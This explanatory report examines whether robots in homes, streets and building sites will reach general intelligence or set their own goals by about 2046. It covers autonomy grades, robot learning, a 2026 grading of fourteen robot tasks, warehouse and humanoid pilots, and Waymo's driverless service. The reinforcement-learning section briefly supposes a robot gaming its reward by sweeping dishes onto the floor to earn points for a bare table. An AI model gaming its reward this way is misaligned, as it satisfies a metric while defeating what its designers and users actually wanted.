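# Will robots in unstructured settings reach general intelligence or set their own goals within two decades?

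## What is being forecast: robot work, general intelligence and self-set goals

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them through motors. Since the later twentieth century, most have worked in factories, where engineers arrange the space around the machine and each part arrives when and where it should. Homes, streets and building sites are unstructured settings, without this arrangement. The forecast is whether robots in such settings will have general intelligence, or set their own goals, within about two decades, by around 2046.

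The question has no single answer because it combines achievements that could arrive many years apart. A robot might fold laundry reliably in any house but be unable to do anything else. Even a robot that could do almost any job a person can do might work only on request, without setting its own goals. Several well-known definitions of "general intelligence" also leave out physical work, so a computer with no body could satisfy them.

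### Four grades of autonomy

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. The book contrasts this with classical automation, in which engineers constrain the task and workspace so that the robot doesn't need to make decisions. A factory welding robot uses sensor readings to correct its motors, but it can do its job because people designed the factory and the robot together.

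Between the welding arm and the android butler of science fiction lie several steps. A robot in a kitchen can illustrate four grades:

1. The robot repeats a programmed motion. An arm on the counter swings to a fixed point and pours. If someone has moved the cup, the coffee goes on the counter.
2. The robot does a given task in a prepared place. A camera lets it find the cup anywhere on a marked tray, but the cups are all of one kind, the lighting never changes and nobody reaches across.
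3. The robot carries out a given goal in an unfamiliar place. In a stranger's flat, someone asks it to clear up after dinner. It has to find the sink, tell leftovers from rubbish and open a dishwasher of a make absent from its training.
4. The robot decides what is worth doing. Nobody has asked for anything, and it settles on descaling the kettle, or on practising with the whisk, or on leaving the kitchen alone.

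A robot needs far more skill to work in a stranger's flat than in a prepared kitchen. The fourth grade differs in where the robot's goals come from, and the skill required may stay the same.

Sub-goals slightly blur the line between assigned and self-set goals. A robot clearing a table may first move a chair that blocks its way. Nobody mentioned the chair, but moving it serves the order, so it is not a self-set goal. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) rank machine autonomy along similar lines in *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on the ethics of robots that keep learning. At their lowest level, a system finds its own way to an assigned goal. At the next, it also divides the task into sub-goals. A higher level is "open-ended learning", in which designers assign only the general job of learning as much as possible, and signals such as novelty or surprise steer the robot towards new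 targets. They reserve the setting of final goals for human or full autonomy, and leave it aside.

Open-ended learning is hard to classify. The robot picks each target, but its designers picked the rule that makes a target attractive, so whether the robot chooses its own goals depends on how far back one traces their origin. Van Lier and colleagues also observe that this much autonomy is far from what applied robotics requires, since developers mostly build a robot for a particular purpose. They still see a practical use for it where instructions are vague or the surroundings unknown, and the robot needs skills that nobody planned for.

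General ability and goal-choosing can each exist without the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats a software agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator may run unattended in the background. Similarly, a robot able to cook any dish might stand idle until somebody orders dinner. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner as autonomous in that it takes over the owner's decisions about when and where to clean. People still supply the purpose, a clean floor. But a few lines of code could make a toy robot select an object at random and push it, so that it picks its own targets without any general ability.

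Capability and self-set goals are not completely separate. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, and van Lier and colleagues allow for the possibility, however remote, that a robot might select its own objectives or override assigned ones during a delegated task. Still, a rise in robots' skill is weak evidence about when they will set their own goals, and scales that combine the two obscure this. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) proposes five levels. A level-one robot reliably does a single well-defined task, and a level-four robot performs robustly on a broad range of unseen tasks. Level five requires self-awareness as well as all-purpose usefulness, so a robot that did everything a household needs could still fall short of it by lacking self-awareness.

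### Unstructured places and the difficulty of contact

An unstructured setting is a place that nobody has arranged for the robot, where the objects, layout and people change. Tidiness matters little, so a bin of jumbled bolts under a fixed factory camera is more structured than a spotless flat the robot has never entered. Settings also vary in how structured they are. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) rates a car as highly autonomous if it can complete a journey both on a clear highway and through dense, unpredictable city traffic, and as less autonomous if it can operate only under tight control.

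Factory parts are mostly rigid, so leaving the factory also changes what the robot has to handle. *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists cables, drinking glasses, cloth and, in surgery, human tissue among the objects that are hard to sense or model. Six numbers are enough to describe the position and orientation of a rigid object such as a mug, but no short list of numbers can describe how a tea towel is arranged, because the distances between its points change as it folds. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) therefore describes deformable objects as having an effectively infinite number of degrees of freedom.

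When a robot washes a cup, getting to the sink is usually easier than handling the cup. Navigation mostly aims to avoid contact, so a robot that keeps a hand's breadth from the furniture can tolerate an error of a centimetre or two. Manipulation (grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects) requires contact. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the hand closes on an object, it may hide the object from the camera, and the object may change shape. Success can then depend on where the fingers touch, how hard they press and whether the grip is stable. Images show little of this. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model that predicts what the camera will see next can show the hand reaching the right object but get the friction or the force wrong.

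The physics also changes abruptly when contact changes. Moving the hand does nothing to the cup until the fingers touch it. Once they grip it, the cup moves with the hand, and if they slip, different equations apply. *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (2026) attributes the difficulty of planning with contact to these smooth phases with sudden transitions between them. A planner has to work out which contacts to make and break, and in what order, as well as how to move.

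Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that pushes a bottle across a table in the same way and with the same force every time. The bottle always ends up somewhere slightly different, partly because of the microscopic surface of the table. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks*, which recounts the example, adds that people correct for such variation many times a day without thinking about it.

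### Moravec's paradox

Chess software can beat strong human players, but in 2024 Popular Science still described picking one chess piece out of a cluttered pile as a feat of engineering for a robot. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was comparatively easy to give a computer adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made the same point in the 1980s.

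Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain does both superbly and without conscious effort. Arithmetic and formal reasoning are recent, and people do them slowly and badly. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Moravec later extrapolated from the retina to estimate that a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions per second to match a human brain, though he called the extrapolation risky. Single graphics processors now exceed that rate for simple arithmetic, but robots did not gain manual skill as a result, which suggests that they lacked more than raw computing power.

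The paradox is a generalisation from experience and does not rule out progress. In a forecast, it is a reason not to infer physical skill from success in language or mathematics.

### How a robot policy is learned

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Gammelli and colleagues write it as π(u | x), the probability of action u in state x. For a kitchen robot, x might include camera images and joint angles, and u might be the next motor command. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but they can't list every state that a home might produce, so the robot can instead learn the rule from data.

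In learning by demonstration, a person performs the task, often by controlling the robot from a distance (teleoperation). The recordings pair each state with the action the person took, and a training program adjusts the policy until its predicted actions come close to the recorded ones. The main weakness is that small errors can grow when the robot runs alone. If its hand drifts a centimetre off the path, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contains, so the next prediction is worse and the hand drifts further. Engineers call this covariate shift. Even without it, long chores often fail. If a chore has twenty steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chore succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A well-known algorithm called DAgger reduces the drift by letting the robot run its own faulty policy and then having an expert label every state it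 reached with the correct action. The program adds those labels to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, needs no demonstrator. The robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training increases the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, which is no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. A designer might award a point for each clean plate in the rack. If a plate breaks after two minutes, the algorithm has to identify which of thousands of movements was responsible. Trying out actions breaks dishes, and in a home it could hurt someone. The reward may also fail to capture what the designer meant. If the robot earns points for a bare table, it can earn the same points by sweeping the dishes on to the floor.

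Either method can be used to train robots cheaply and safely in simulation, where dropping ten thousand plates overnight does no damage. The difficulty returns when the policy moves to a physical kitchen, especially in tasks that depend on contact, because the robot's grip will be slightly wrong if the simulator's friction was. Gammelli and colleagues report that simulators are rapidly becoming more realistic. They also describe "world models", which learn from video how scenes change over time and can generate more situations for training.

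They see data as a fundamental bottleneck because recordings of robots at work are expensive, limited in scale and specific to one kind of body, while ordinary video is plentiful. Language models, by contrast, could learn from the text of the internet. Google, Berkeley and 32 other laboratories pooled data from many kinds of robot into a collection called RT-X, which covered around 500 types of task when Popular Science described it. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, get more out of the scarce robot data by building on earlier training with pictures and text.

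In both methods, people set the robot's goal, either by demonstrating a task or by designing a reward. Better training of this kind could enable a robot to clear up a stranger's flat on request, but it gives the robot no reason to decide for itself that the flat needs clearing.

### Whether general intelligence includes physical work

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree on whether it requires physical skills. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten equally weighted abilities, including reading and writing, working memory, visual processing and speed. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025 that newer ones have since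 overtaken, scored 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4, released two years earlier. Their list includes planning steps towards a specific goal, but not choosing the goal.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They concede, though, that a system might need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world. Two of the rival definitions they review may require physical ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which could cover manual jobs, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included among his tests for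 AGI working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which plainly requires a robot.

*Physical AI* (2026) defines "physical AGI" entirely by bodily competence. Such a system must act effectively across tasks, environments and robot bodies, and must acquire new competence when its existing knowledge is insufficient, without a redesign for each task.

Suppose that in 2040 a system scores 100% on the list of Hendrycks and colleagues and controls a robot arm that drops one cup in five. The forecast would have come true by their definition of general intelligence, but not by Marcus's kitchen test or the standard of physical AGI. Under the OpenAI wording, the answer would depend on how much economically valuable work is manual.

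Forecast dates also depend on the definition. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform whose figures shift as people update their estimates, the median date has stood at 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. The question with the later date includes a robot requirement. According to the wording reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions. It must also pass a two-hour test in which human judges try to expose it as a machine, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains, so the robot requirement may not explain the whole three-year gap. Building a model car from a kit takes fine manipulation, but a robot could do it at a prepared table, so the 2030 forecast does not cover harder tasks such as cooking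 in a kitchen the robot has never seen.

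## Fourteen robot tasks graded in 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed how well robots perform fourteen tasks from industry, housework and navigation. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged each task by the best robot for it, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or that a person steers, which excludes most industrial robots now in use.

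For each task they considered reliability (how often the robot succeeds and how it fails), speed compared with a person, cost and operating limits, and transfer, meaning success with places, objects or tasks absent from training. They then assigned one of five grades:

1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
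3. **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in a controlled place.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a narrow range of conditions.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, pay their way and meet the industry's safety and quality standards.

There is no formula for turning the criteria into a grade, and some tasks are much stricter than others. A laundry robot is allowed to take ten times as long as a person, but a cooking robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. Cooking might have earned a higher grade if the task had been to make one kind of sandwich.

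| Task | Area | Grade, February 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Industry | Production deployment | Robots stow goods and unload boxes in working warehouses |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Navigation | Production deployment | Several vehicles carry out inspections commercially |
| Transport a person inside a building | Navigation | Pilot deployment | Wheelchairs run at an airport, but no single robot does the whole task |
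| Deliver food | Navigation | Pilot deployment | Robots serve paying customers in small zones |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Industry | Validated in lab | A robot did it for an hour, but not at a customer's site |
| Fold basic laundry | Household | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Household | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
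| Connect cables inside a PC case | Industry | Significant limits in lab | Success only with ports that are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Industry | Significant limits in lab | Slow, with no transfer to new objects |
| Water plants | Household | Significant limits in lab | Robots pour water on leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Household | Significant limits in lab | No robot does all three parts of the job |
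| Take out the trash | Household | Significant limits in lab | No robot has taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Cook simple meals | Household | Early research stage | No robot has made a whole pasta dish or learned new recipes as required |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Industry | Early research stage | A robot positions planks, but a person does the screwing |

Robots had reached real-world use in all three navigation tasks, but in only one of the eleven that involve handling objects. Driverless taxis, which are not among the fourteen tasks, fit this pattern. None of the six household tasks had a grade above "validated in lab".

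Rivière and Denain see transferring skills to new tasks and places as the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot that its makers have adjusted for one task in one place. The battery maker CATL, for example, claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, even though the attached cables twist and sag. The cable task still has a low grade because nobody has shown a robot doing similar work inside a cramped computer case. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but speed matters less because a robot can make up much of the difference by working 20 hours a day.

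A single average hides this variety. According to Stanford's AI Index, humanoid robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*), but the best laundry robots rarely fail with a T-shirt.

### Warehouse robots

Amazon's Vulcan is the review's main example of a robot in production. It picks goods from fabric shelves and stows new stock on them, using sensors that measure force. Such sensing matters on a crowded shelf because, according to Amazon, older industrial robots that hit something unexpectedly either stopped or smashed through it, often without registering the contact.

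Amazon arranged almost everything in Vulcan's workplace except the goods. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing system. A person checks each item, keeps out unsuitable ones such as liquids and lays the rest on a conveyor. The items wait in a rack with 32 slots until the software finds a suitable gap on a shelf. One machine turns the item to the right angle and another pulls aside the elastic bands across the shelf. The main arm then pushes the existing stock aside with a thin metal plank and feeds the new item in. The stock varies, with more than a million different products in a single warehouse, and so does the clutter in each compartment.

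Human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts. The robot stowed the item correctly in 85.86% of them. In another 9.31% it failed but kept hold of the item, which could go back to the rack for another try. The remaining 4.83% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor. The robot succeeded about 91% of the time when it placed an item in free space, but only about 67% when it first had to sweep other items aside. Contact with loose objects was therefore still difficult, even in a workplace that engineers had built around the robot.

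These results conflict with the review's account of warehouse work. Rivière and Denain define their picking task as requiring over 99% reliability, and they report from interviews with roboticists that such deployments exceed this and may reach 99.9%. Vulcan's stowing arm reaches only about 95%, even when harmless retries count as successes. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) reports that Robin, an older Amazon arm that lifts packages with suction cups, succeeded in about 94% of roughly 60,000 picks in one set of evaluation data. The roboticists may have had easier jobs in mind, or counted only failures that cause damage, which occurred in 0.24% of Vulcan's attempts. The production grade fairly describes how companies use these machines, but the 99% figure needs better evidence.

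A robot can be useful well below 99%. In March 2025 Vulcan stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. One person can feed three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour, though other people also spend time on defects. According to Chain Store Age, Amazon estimates that its robots can handle about 75% of the types of item it stores, and people handle the rest. The trial was still small in mid-2025. Leonida (2025) reported in *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that it had grown from six robots to 30 at one site in Spokane, Washington, while people were stowing items by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

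Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, has a simpler job. It unloads heavy cardboard boxes from shipping containers onto a conveyor belt, apparently faster than a person. The boxes vary in weight, but the type of object, the starting point and the destination are fixed. An employee has to bring the robot to each container. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000. They also note that Stretch is fully available commercially, so it is better evidence for the production grade than Vulcan, which was officially in a beta phase in 2025.

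### Failures per shift

Small differences in reliability greatly change how many human helpers a group of robots needs. Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift. It fails 50 times at 95% reliability, ten times at 99%, and once at 99.9%. If a person takes three minutes to deal with each failure, the arm needs 150 minutes of help per shift at 95%, 30 at 99%, and three at 99.9%. One helper could then look after at most three arms at 95%, 16 at 99%, or 160 at 99.9%. The real limits would be lower, because two arms sometimes fail at once and one has to wait.

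The number of failures also rises with speed. In August 2026 the Chinese company X Square Robot (2026) reported that its arm had moved 1,816 parcels an hour from a jumbled pile to a sorting line, with over 98% accuracy. At exactly 98%, the arm would make about 290 errors in eight hours, or one every 100 seconds. If each error took three minutes to fix, nearly two people would be needed to correct the errors of a single arm.

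Many errors do less harm than that. X Square's arm recovered one misrouted parcel itself, and Vulcan's harmless retries waste only seconds. Vulcan's defects are more serious. At the rates Hudson and colleagues measured, one station would produce about 100 defects in eight hours. They conclude that expanding the system will require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects, even though it already works at close to a person's speed.

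### Napkins and towels

Folding cloth is a harder test of handling than moving boxes. In April 2025 the Californian company DYNA Robotics reported that its DYNA-1 model had folded napkins for 24 hours without human help, with 99.4% success, at 60% of human speed. Early accounts put the total at more than 700 napkins. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, and Rivière and Denain both put it at more than 850.

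Each time, two stationary arms took a napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. The task varied only in how the cloth fell, though SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that separating exactly one napkin from the stack was itself difficult. The speed is less impressive than it sounds, because folding 850 napkins in 24 hours means one about every 100 seconds, which implies that the person in the comparison took about a minute over each.

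The length of the run matters more than the success rate. Earlier robot foundation models (large models trained on varied data to control many robots and tasks) often succeeded about 80% of the time in single trials of complex tasks, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Over longer periods, they tended to get stuck in states they could not recover from. A jam is worse than a badly folded napkin because it can stop all later work until somebody arrives.

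Even so, one day without a jam is limited evidence. If each fold has an independent probability p of causing a jam, the chance of completing 850 folds without one is (1 − p)⁸⁵⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 0.35%. The run is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to roughly one jam in 280 folds.

Commercial use has since provided a larger sample. At Monster Laundry, DYNA's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed. That is about 2,200 towels a day, and about 22 of them would have failed. heise online reports that DYNA's robots work in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day. Towels and napkins are uniform, but a family's washing might include an inside-out jumper and a child's dungarees. DYNA has also folded shirts of different fabrics and sizes, at about 40 an hour, and has run its robots in an office lobby and a car park.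 Rivière and Denain kept laundry at "validated in lab" because no company had deployed a robot for the full range of basic clothing.

### Figure's humanoids at work

Figure, a Californian company, has tried humanoid robots on two repetitive industrial jobs. In the first, a robot moves packages between conveyor belts, turning them so that a scanner can read their barcodes. The belts and package types were fixed, but the order and position of the packages varied. In the one-hour demonstration that the review assessed, the robot handled cardboard boxes quickly and soft plastic packages more gently. It was about 95% accurate and roughly four times slower than an average worker.

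Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes a later, longer run at Figure's headquarters, where several robots took turns sorting packages for more than 24 hours. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said they had sorted more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures". At the earlier accuracy of 95%, they would have made about 1,500 errors, so either the robots had become much more accurate or Adcock was counting breakdowns, not misplaced packages.

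The second job was at a BMW factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. A Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. It had to position each part to within 5 millimetres in about two seconds. The parts, racks and fixture were the same every day, so the robot only had to correct small differences in position. BMW also adapted the building to the robot, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

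Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in over 1,250 hours. It gives the targets (over 99% of loads correct and no human interventions per shift) but not the results. Those totals average about 72 parts an hour, or one load of three every 150 seconds, while the job required a cycle of 84 seconds. Waiting for the production line could explain the difference. If 99% of loads were correct, a ten-hour shift at the average pace would include two or three failed loads. The robot's forearm failed more often than its other components.

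The pilot was also smaller than its publicity suggested. In February 2025 Adcock described a "fleet" carrying out "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. BMW told Fortune (2025) that until March a robot had only practised outside production hours, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited task during production. Months of regular work on a production line are still a real advance for humanoids, but the job was feasible mostly because it was so repetitive.

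Figure's next robot at the plant has a more variable task, collecting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) explains that the parts may have shifted or rotated in their containers or may partly hide one another, so a fixed series of movements would be unreliable. The robot also has to pull a heavy cart. Figure has published no success rate for this work.

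### Grades that later results have changed

By December 2026, package sorting had the strongest case for a higher grade. The review graded it "validated in lab" because Rivière and Denain knew of no real-world deployment. X Square's arm has since fed parcels into what the company calls a live sorting workflow, turning labels towards the scanner and flattening soft packages, so "pilot deployment" now seems more accurate. Larger projects are still at the planning stage. The logistics company GXO intends to put up to 1,000 humanoids made by Apptronik into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

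The evidence that robots can transfer tidying skills to new homes is also stronger now, because Figure's robots completed 56% of whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. That rate is still too low for a pilot grade.

Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) covers a model from the company Generalist. Its result suggests that robots can now be very reliable at more than simple picking or handling uniform cloth. But neither folding boxes nor fixing vacuum cleaners is among the fourteen tasks. The closest task, inserting small objects, requires success with objects absent from training.

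Some of the low grades appear to have held. In January 2026, the roboticist Benjie Holson set challenges that included taking out the trash and frying an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reported no known announced solution to any of them.

### Acrobatics and the "blind gymnast"

Videos of humanoids give a different impression of their abilities. In February 2026, robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins and backflips at a gala in Beijing, and later that year a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than the human world record. But in May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take around 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Its maker, Galbot, said that newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot also had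 to retrain the robot for every new product.

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the reason for this contrast the "blind gymnast" problem. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* explains that a robot can practise a movement in simulation many times in a few seconds. If the simulation is close to reality, the robot can then perform the movement like a blindfolded gymnast doing a familiar routine, but it falls when an unexpected kerb, wall or small child gets in the way.

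Dancing suits this kind of training because a flat floor is easy to simulate. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, says "the floor doesn't do anything". Engineers can add random obstacles to the simulation so the robot learns to cope with kerbs, but contact with objects remains harder to simulate.

Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, points out in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm may simply look "cool", while the same dance by a humanoid can mislead people about what else it can do. Acrobatics are evidence of strong motors and good balance, which useful robots will often need, but they are very little evidence that a robot can handle objects or repeat a job hundreds of times a day for years. The market reflects this, with entertainment, data collection and research accounting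 for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

### Building sites and other outdoor work

Building sites combine repetitive jobs with a workplace that changes constantly. Demand for robots could be large because the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers. Rivière and Denain say that the robots now used on building sites mostly specialise in single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. Their review doesn't grade any building or farm work, so it gives no success rates for either. They argue that robots' inability to transfer skills to new situations is tolerable in a warehouse but would be a serious obstacle on a building site.

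The clearest outdoor successes are in jobs that involve travel but little or no handling of objects. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks that haul material around remote mines with minimal human oversight. The Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle, can film pipes and cables at depths up to 300 metres, although its battery lasts only two hours. Wheeled delivery robots operate around more people and traffic, and occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road.

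## Driverless cars from first races to paid service

Among robots that work in open, changing places, the driverless car has the longest record at a single repetitive task. The route and the traffic differ on every trip, but the job is always to carry people from one point to another without hitting anything. The passenger chooses the destination, so the car sets no goals of its own. The main steps in its history have dates, so we can count the years from a convincing demonstration to a paid service.

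### Three races and the first rides

On 13 March 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, with a prize of $1 million. No vehicle finished the 150-mile route. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.32 miles, about 5% of the route.

DARPA held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles of desert with three narrow tunnels and more than 100 sharp turns. Five vehicles completed the course, and all but one of the 23 finalists got further than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour.

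The third race, on 3 November 2007, took place on the streets of a closed air base in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to obey traffic rules and share the road with each other and with human-driven cars. A team from Carnegie Mellon and General Motors won the $2 million prize. The race was the first convincing demonstration of something close to a taxi's job, although there were no pedestrians.

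Google began its own car project in 2009. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its prototypes. The project became Waymo, a company that Google's parent, Alphabet, still owns. Waymo started charging for rides around Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, usually with an employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the general public rides there with nobody at the wheel.

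Waymo grew slowly at first, reporting its first million miles without a human driver only in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek calculated that at this rate Waymo would reach a million rides a week by early 2026. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts the 2026 figure at more than 500,000 paid rides a week, about half of that projection.

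### The services in late 2026

Alphabet counted 15 US cities with Waymo service in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars around San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix and smaller numbers elsewhere, for a total of at least 3,600.

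Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo still accounts for only about one mile in 16,000.

It is also unclear whether the service covers its costs, a requirement for Rivière and Denain's "production deployment" grade. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division has other businesses, and some of Waymo's spending is for expansion, so the loss on an ordinary ride could be much smaller than those totals suggest. Empty driving adds to the cost. Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California that quarter, according to calculations from state filings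 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's main American rivals are Amazon's Zoox, which carries passengers in Las Vegas, and Tesla. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In China the largest services are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a scale Waymo has also reached.

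### Crash rates against human drivers

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
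| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate because police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes. It also weights the human figures toward the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts.

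The allowance for unreported crashes makes a modest difference. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and crashes are more frequent late at night. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the result doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

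Deaths are too rare to support a comparison on their own. At the US rate of about 40,000 road deaths a year, average driving would produce three or four deaths over 271.3 million miles. The evidence on serious injuries is stronger, because Waymo's cars were in about three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has checked Waymo's record independently. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it counted only crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, and found that Waymo's rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The advantage has lasted as the service grew. An earlier company study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles,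 and the current record covers 38 times that distance.

The reduction varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected from human drivers. In rear-end collisions, they had 88, against an expected 169. The gap is probably smaller there because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

### What remote staff do

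A car with nobody at the wheel may still get help from a person elsewhere. Waymo described how this works in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. In an ambiguous situation, the driving software sends a request to a pool of remote agents. An agent might check whether anyone is still in the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the software can reject the advice.

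The agents don't watch the cars continuously, and they don't steer, brake or prevent collisions. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by the date of the letter nobody had used it outside training. A separate team in the United States deals with the police, passengers and tow trucks after a crash. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

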